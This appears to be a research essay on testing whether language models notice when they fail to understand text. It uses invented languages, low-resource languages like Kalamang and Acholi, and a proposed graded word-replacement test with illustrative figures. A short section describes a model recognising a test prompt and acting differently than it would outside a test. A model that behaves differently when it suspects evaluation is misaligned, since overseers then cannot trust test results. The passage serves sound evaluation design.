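On one view, a model that declines a text because an internal signal marks it as unfamiliar has monitored its comprehension. This would be *procedural metacognition*, which means monitoring and controlling thought through simple rules, without any explicit idea of what one knows. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* gives the example of seeking more information when something is hard to remember. An animal or a model could follow such a rule without being able to describe it. Subias and colleagues add that people may rely on external cues when they judge their own knowledge, so it would be odd to rule out metacognition in an animal for doing the same. Hampton also accepts a broad definition for practical purposes. A student who studies the longest chapters hardest is regulating her learning well, even if she never examines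 her memory.

The opposite answer is that familiarity describes the text's relation to the training data, while comprehension describes what the model can do with the text. Someone with access to the training data could calculate a text's familiarity without running the model, so familiarity would be a public cue in Hampton's sense. Subias and colleagues attribute to Perner the philosopher's version of this objection, that being in a state is different from knowing that one is in it. A model can fail to understand a text, and even behave differently as a result, without representing that it doesn't understand.

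For this test, the first answer is the better starting point, because tracking comprehension does not require self-knowledge in Perner's sense. But a signal tracks comprehension only if it changes when comprehension changes. Familiarity usually does, because models understand familiar kinds of text better. It fails when an ordinary-looking term has no meaning, or when the model can use a strange string. Familiarity is therefore a useful but imperfect signal for monitoring comprehension, and the two middle cells of the design show how far it falls short.

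Researchers could separate noticed incomprehension from noticed strangeness more directly by changing the model instead of the test, much as the magnetic pulses changed a monkey's memory. They would train one copy of a model on Kivari text with English translations and another on the same text without translations. Both would see Kivari equally often, but only the first should understand it well. If both copies stopped asking for translations, the model's earlier requests had probably depended on unfamiliarity, whereas if only the first stopped, they had probably depended on comprehension. The training would have to avoid rewarding or demonstrating translator calls, and the researchers would need to check how much the second copy had learned from the Kivari text alone.

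### When the model recognises a test

A model can also decline because it recognises the type of prompt. Papers about invented languages are public, and a model trained on them may have learned that a maths problem made of nonsense syllables is probably a test of whether it will admit ignorance. Its refusal would then reflect what it learned about such tests in training. Recognition could also lead a model to answer. It may treat the text as a puzzle from a linguistics competition and try to decipher it, even though it would have asked for a translation of the same text in an email.

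Besides drawing a fresh private seed, researchers should vary the syllable pattern, for example by using words that end in vowels or begin with two consonants. If every published test uses syllables like "kir" and "nuf", a new language may look like another test of a familiar kind.

Researchers could remove this clue more thoroughly by writing the invented language in a little-used alphabet, so that the model sees no nonsense syllables in Latin letters. But this also makes the text look stranger, which is the problem they are trying to solve. They would need to compare it with English written in the same alphabet, and check that the model can read that English. If the model declines both equally often, it is probably responding to the script.

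Few people would send an assistant an arithmetic exercise in a language they can't identify, but many might ask about a note from a neighbour. A more natural version of the test could begin "I found this on my door. Do I need to do anything today?" followed by a short message in the invented language. The same introduction should also come before messages in English and in a readable but odd spelling. The introduction can give the model clues, since a note on a door is likely to be about noise, parking or a parcel, so the checks on what the model can guess have to include it.

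Researchers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks that the text looks like a test, but finding none proves little. They can also ask the model directly, preferably in a separate conversation, because the question would suggest the idea. Comparing how the model responds to the same invented text in two settings is more informative. If the model declines the text in an exam-style prompt but answers it when it appears as a neighbour's note, its refusals in the exam depend on more than whether it understands the words.

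## What the results say about real languages

A model that asks for a translation of Kivari, an invented language, may still answer confidently in Igbo. The argument for the method applies to real languages only if its sixth premise is true, which is that what holds for the invented language also holds for real ones. There is reason to doubt this premise, because researchers try to remove everything recognisable from an invented language, while real languages contain much that a model can recognise.

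### Clues in real languages

| Feature of a real language | How it can help a model understand | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Loanwords | An international word such as "telefon" gives away the topic. | The word may have changed its meaning, or only look borrowed. |
| Names | A place name suggests a country and a subject. | An ordinary word can pass for a name. |
| Related languages | Knowing Spanish helps with Catalan. | The model may read the text as the language it knows better. |
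| Familiar script | Spellings overlap with those of known words. | The text looks ordinary even if most of its words are unknown. |
| Stray training text | A word list or a Bible translation teaches some common words. | The model may know the words from one kind of text and misread them in another. |
| Grammar and idiom | A familiar ending or word order narrows down the meaning. | Reading word by word can produce a sensible but wrong sentence. |

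Kivari and Toqal have two of these features, the Latin alphabet and English grammar. They have no related languages and no stray text in the training data, and the checks for leaks are meant to catch loanwords and names.

A language's closeness to another, such as Spanish, can help a model more than a large amount of text online. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, asked three models about short scenarios in 12 languages, for example who had deceived whom. GPT-4o's estimated accuracy was 92% in Catalan, 82% in English, 72% in Greek and 59% in Japanese, while people scored at least 94% in every language. All three models did better in languages closer to Spanish. Japanese has far more text online than Catalan, so a shortage of text can't explain why accuracy was lower in Japanese. None of the models is newer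 than early 2025, and later ones may do better.

*A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect of Switzerland. Without any help, GPT-4.1 scored 22.6 on chrF++ when translating Tuatschin into English, compared with 11.3 for Kalamang, a Papuan language of Indonesia, and 10.9 for Mandan, a Siouan language of the United States. The researchers think its pretraining data probably included related Romansh text.

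Text that happens to be in the training data can give a model a lopsided vocabulary. In *Sunflower*, Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) collected training text for two models specialising in Ugandan languages and found usable Bible translations in 28 languages, some apparently in archaic wording. A model that has learned a language mainly from such text may have learned the word for "prophet" but not the one for "passport".

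Models also know little about the grammar of small languages. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) turned a database of 2,660 languages into multiple-choice questions, such as whether adjectives come before nouns. GPT-4o got 36.7% right, no better than always picking the most common answer to each question. Knowing facts about a grammar is different from using it to read, but a model that assumes the usual pattern may still misread a language with an unusual one. Kivari can't reveal this weakness because it always uses English word order.

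### Falling back on a neighbour

Volunteers who tested the Sunflower models found that the models sometimes replied in the wrong language, especially when the right one had little training text. For example, they replied in Acholi instead of Dopadhola, a related language with less training text.

Answering a Dopadhola question in Acholi is harder to score than mistaking Kivari, an invented language, for Hungarian. A model that mistakes Kivari for Hungarian has understood nothing, but one that answers in Acholi may have understood the question and lacked only the words to reply in Dopadhola. The user may even be able to follow the answer. To determine whether the model understood, a speaker of both languages would have to check whether the reply addresses the question.

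Translators can make the same mistake. Jayarao and colleagues report that for some low-resource languages, their 122-billion-parameter translator defaulted to a better-supported related language. They tested only languages in which it was reliable, but a model that requests a translation from another real language may get back one that is fluent but wrong, which never happens with the dictionary program for Kivari.

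A model can also identify a language correctly and still misread the text. Akera and colleagues asked ChatGPT in Acholi how to apply for a passport in Uganda. It named the language correctly but glossed "karatac", part of the Acholi phrase for a passport, as "kilometres". It also mistook "Atwero" for a place, though the word was capitalised only because it began the sentence. It concluded that the user wanted to know a distance, and asked which Atwero they meant.

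Someone coding the responses quickly might count that as a request for help, but the question was about a town that nobody had mentioned. The model could process enough Acholi to build a complete question out of the words, but the question was wrong. Akera and colleagues chose this example to show the advantage of their own model, so it doesn't indicate how often ChatGPT makes such errors.

### Kalamang, a nearly unseen language

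Kalamang is probably the best-studied real counterpart to an invented language. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues used it in a benchmark that tested whether models could translate a language they had barely seen. The prompt contained a grammar book, word meanings and example translations. *Cartridges* (2025) lists 375 pairs of sentences among the benchmark's materials and describes Kalamang as virtually absent from the web. The models translated better with the materials than without them. This result started the line of research that includes Bafna and colleagues' ciphers.

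Later models can translate much better when given such material. In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), GPT-4.1's score on Kalamang rose from 17.4 with no materials to 44.7 with the grammar book, and to 58.2 with the book and sentence pairs. However, researchers have become less sure that models learn from the grammatical explanations. *Speaking of Language* (2026) cites studies that question whether models can use them, and Bafna and colleagues note that much of the benefit came from translated examples and vocabulary in the grammar books.

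Models show little sign of progress without the materials. On a different set of Kalamang sentences, Ravikumar and colleagues measured chrF++ scores of 11.3 for GPT-4.1 and 12.0 for the newer GPT-5.2, both low enough to come from irrelevant translations. Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored 11.3 without the materials, but 27.8 when the prompt included dictionary entries and sections of the grammar book.

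Researchers still can't assume that a model has never seen Kalamang, because the grammar book is free to read online and the benchmark has been in use since 2023. *SIEVE* (2026) leaves out sample questions to keep them from leaking into training data, but Ravikumar and colleagues print several test sentences with their translations. Kalamang may therefore become less useful as a nearly unseen language, and researchers can't generate a replacement from a new random seed.

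Ravikumar and colleagues also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on artificial Kalamang sentences with translations. These are some of the results from their best version:

| Meaning of the Kalamang sentence | Model's translation |
|---|---|
| A small ship. | One is small, one is small. |
| He is coming with the net. | He/she hits the bottom net. |
| His teeth look white when he laughs. | Someone "hits the whatsit", which makes their forehead blue. |
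| That tooth of yours is bad. | All the lobsters are dead. |

According to the researchers, when a text contains unknown words, the model mostly fails by repeating words that stand out or inserting unrelated content. The first three translations still contain something from the original, such as the net, the small size, or a part of the body with a colour. The Kalamang word for the ship, "kapal", is also the ordinary Indonesian word. Gemini can almost certainly translate it from Indonesian, so a loanword helps only if the model links it to the same word in the other language.

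These translations don't show whether the model detected gaps in its knowledge. Its training data contained only sentences with translations, so it included no examples of declining to translate, and the prompt was simply a request for a translation.

Ciphered languages produce similar errors. Bafna and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 disguised German with a list of word meanings. One word was missing from the list, which gave an irrelevant word as the closest match, and the model wrote "paranoid relationships" instead of "parasocial relationships". In disguised Marathi, a word was also missing from the materials, and the model wrote "escalated quickly" instead of "quickly dispersed". An invented language can therefore reproduce at least one kind of failure seen in real ones, where a model fills a gap with something that reads well.

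### Nine real languages outside the training

The best evidence in *Translate-R1* about real languages comes from nine languages that Jayarao and colleagues left out of the model's training. Hindi, Turkish and Korean are high-resource, and Igbo, Shona, Sesotho, Oromo, Tswana and Maori are low-resource. The table compares Qwen3-4B before and after training with the confidence gate.

| Task | Untrained, % correct | Untrained, tool usage % | Gated, % correct | Gated, tool usage % |
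|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, low-resource | 23.7 | 8 | 58.0 | 56 |
| Maths, high-resource | 56.7 | 0 | 59.3 | 32 |
| Multiple choice, low-resource | 43.0 | 2 | 73.7 | 50 |
| Multiple choice, high-resource | 80.0 | 0 | 82.7 | 26 |

On maths problems in low-resource languages, the trained model's accuracy was 34 percentage points higher than the untrained model's. If there were 50 problems per language, as was usual in this study, the margin of error is about 7 points. A model trained with a fixed penalty for each call solved only 48.0% of the problems.

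The results in Igbo and Maori are better evidence of transfer than the 18.7-point gain in Kivari and Toqal, because the trained model had practised on Kivari and Toqal and may only have learned to recognise their syllables. It had not practised on Igbo or Maori, so its behaviour there must come from something that carries over between languages. The model also understands some of the held-out languages better than others, and it used the translator more in those it understood less.

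That something could still be superficial. All six low-resource languages use the Latin alphabet, like most of those in the training data, whereas Hindi and Korean don't. A model that had learned to translate anything unfamiliar in Latin letters would produce much the same pattern. Results for Turkish, a high-resource language written in Latin letters, could show whether a model follows such a rule, but Jayarao and colleagues report only group averages.

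The same applies to similarities between related languages. Shona, Sesotho and Tswana are Bantu languages, like Zulu, Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Lingala in the training data, and Oromo is related to Somali. Maori has no close relative in the training data, so a separate result for it would be useful. Qwen3-4B's pretraining data may also have included any of the nine languages, so they don't guarantee zero exposure.

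The tool usage figures probably count calls rather than problems, as they do for the invented languages. If so, the gated model translated between 56% and 100% of the low-resource maths problems and between 32% and 64% of the high-resource ones. The model therefore probably translated a larger share of the low-resource problems, but this isn't certain because the ranges overlap slightly.

The test problems may have made the translator look better than it is. The same large model had translated them out of English, and the researchers had discarded problems that did not translate back correctly. Text written by Igbo speakers might be harder to translate. However, the trained model also improved on MGSM, a maths benchmark by other researchers. Its average score in Swahili and Telugu, which were not in its training, rose from 51.4% to 83.2%. Telugu has its own script, so the Latin-alphabet rule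 is less likely to explain the improvement, although the scores are averages across both languages.

### Is partial understanding worse than none?

Unlike Kivari, Acholi and Igbo have speakers who may rely on a model's answer. Partial understanding also makes errors harder to spot, for both the model and the user. When a model misreads only "gives away" in Mara's problem, the other words still seem familiar, so a model that relies on familiarity would have little basis for stopping.

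Qwen3-4B's behaviour before training fits this worry. On maths, its tool usage was 43.0% in the invented languages but only 8% in the six held-out low-resource languages, where it failed about three quarters of the problems. On multiple-choice questions in those low-resource languages, its tool usage was 2% and it failed more than half. A researcher who had tested the model only in Kivari and Toqal would have greatly overestimated how often it seeks help in real languages.

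There is still a good case for testing models on languages they cannot understand at all. If missing meaning gets easier to detect as more of it is missing, a model that fails to detect that a text is unreadable is unlikely to detect that one is half-readable. The untrained model used its tools most where it understood least, which is consistent with this assumption. The extreme case also has a known right response, so researchers can use it to find faults in their prompts and scoring before testing languages where the right response is debatable.

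A bad result with an invented language is a warning that a model may also do badly with real ones, though a good result offers little reassurance. The warning can be wrong, because a model may treat obvious nonsense as a puzzle to solve but still ask for help with a real letter in Oromo.

Bafna and colleagues also caution that findings from their ciphered languages carry over to a real language only if it resembles the well-supported languages behind the ciphers, for example in family or grammar. Their method can't reproduce properties that no well-supported language has, and it can't provide insights into one particular language. They want it to supplement studies of real low-resource languages, and warn that relying on it alone could erase what is distinctive about languages that researchers already neglect.

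These claims are about learning a language from material in the prompt. Similar grammar would not be enough for comprehension monitoring, which depends heavily on what the model can recognise. Bafna and colleagues left out resemblances to related languages to separate what a model learns from scratch from what it already knows. They suggest disguising only part of a text to study the effect of such resemblances.

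### A graded test

The test proposed here applies that idea to comprehension monitoring. It replaces 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the words in a set of problems and measures success and requests for help at each level.

*Evaluating Large Language Models along Dimensions of Language Variation* (2024) already covers much of the comprehension side. It altered the spelling, word forms and vocabulary of well-supported languages by varying amounts and measured how far models' performance fell. Performance on real related languages followed the trends in the artificial ones, which directly supports premise 6 for comprehension. Researchers could use such a series to test monitoring by offering a translator.

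1. Choose problems that the model almost always solves in English.
2. Use a private seed to put the vocabulary in random order. Replace the first quarter of the words at the 25% step, the first half at the 50% step, and so on. A word that has been replaced stays replaced at later steps.
3. Require an answer at every step, without a translator, to find out how much the model can still solve.
4. Run the problems again in new conversations with a translator available, and count the problems on which the model calls it.

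Mara's problem has 12 different words. With six of them replaced, it might read:

> Velkot has 12 tombirak. Each basket safud 7 apples. Velkot bilgan 9 apples tuzep. How dival apples remain?

A reader can work out that there are 12 baskets with 7 apples in each. But the words for "gives" and "away" are hidden, so it is unclear whether to subtract the 9 or add it. The word "remain" hints at subtraction, so a model might reasonably answer 75. Another seed would leave "gives away" in place and hide words that don't affect the answer, so researchers should average over several seeds.

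The next table shows made-up results for two models with the same comprehension. The tracking model asks for help more often as its understanding declines, while the late model rarely asks until most of the text is unreadable. All figures are percentages of problems, and "unaided errors" are wrong answers a model gives without asking for help.

| Words replaced | Solved when help is unavailable | Tracking model asks for help | Tracking model's unaided errors | Late model asks for help | Late model's unaided errors |
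|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 25 | 90 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 10 |
| 50 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 36 |
| 75 | 20 | 85 | 12 | 40 | 48 |
| 100 | 5 | 98 | 2 | 98 | 2 |

If s is the share of problems the model can solve and h is the share on which it asks for help, unaided errors are

(1 − h)(1 − s)

At the 75% step, for example, the late model's rate is 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. A test with only English and a fully invented language would cover just the first and last rows, where the two models are identical. The late model gives nearly all of its extra wrong answers in the middle rows where the two differ. With 100 problems at each step, the margin of error for the difference in help-seeking would be about 12 points, so gaps of 40 and 45 points would be easy to see.

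The formula assumes that, within each step, a model asks for help equally often on problems it could solve and problems it couldn't. Researchers can check this by comparing the two groups. Suppose that at the 50% step the tracking model asks for help on 35 of the 40 problems it fails without help, and on 15 of the 60 it solves. Its unaided error rate would then be 5%, instead of the 20% the formula predicts, and its d-prime within that step would be about 1.8. Both groups contain about the same share of nonsense words, so the strangeness of the text would be unlikely to explain the difference.

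Half-replaced English is only a rough imitation of a half-known language. A model usually knows the common words of a real language better than the rare ones, so a second version should replace the rarest words first. A third could disguise Spanish with a cipher but leave some words intact, to imitate a language with a well-known relative. If the gap appeared in the same place in all three versions, and then in a real language such as Shona, researchers would have much better reason to use invented languages to predict the gap.

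### Which claims an invented language can support

The table applies only if the invented text has passed the checks for leaks and the prompt allowed the model to decline or ask for help.

| Claim | Support from an invented-language result | Further test needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers some texts that it can't understand at all. | Yes | None |
| A reliable translator helps the model with such texts. | Yes | None |
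| Rewarding correct answers can teach a model to translate text in the languages it practises on. | Yes | None |
| The model asks for help because it notices that it doesn't understand. | Only with a further test | Ordinary-looking text it can't understand, and strange text it can |
| What the model learned in training carries over to new languages. | Only with a further test | Languages outside the training data, with a separate result for each |
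| The model notices when it understands only part of a text. | Only with a further test | The graded test, followed by real low-resource languages |
| The model uses an unreliable translator sensibly. | Only with a further test | The same problems with deliberate errors in the translations |
| The model understands Hausa well, or badly. | No | Tasks in Hausa |
| The model will ask for help when it needs to in Hausa. | No | Hausa texts that speakers wrote, with success measured both with and without help |
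| Speakers of small languages often get confident wrong answers. | No | A sample of their real requests, with speakers judging the replies |
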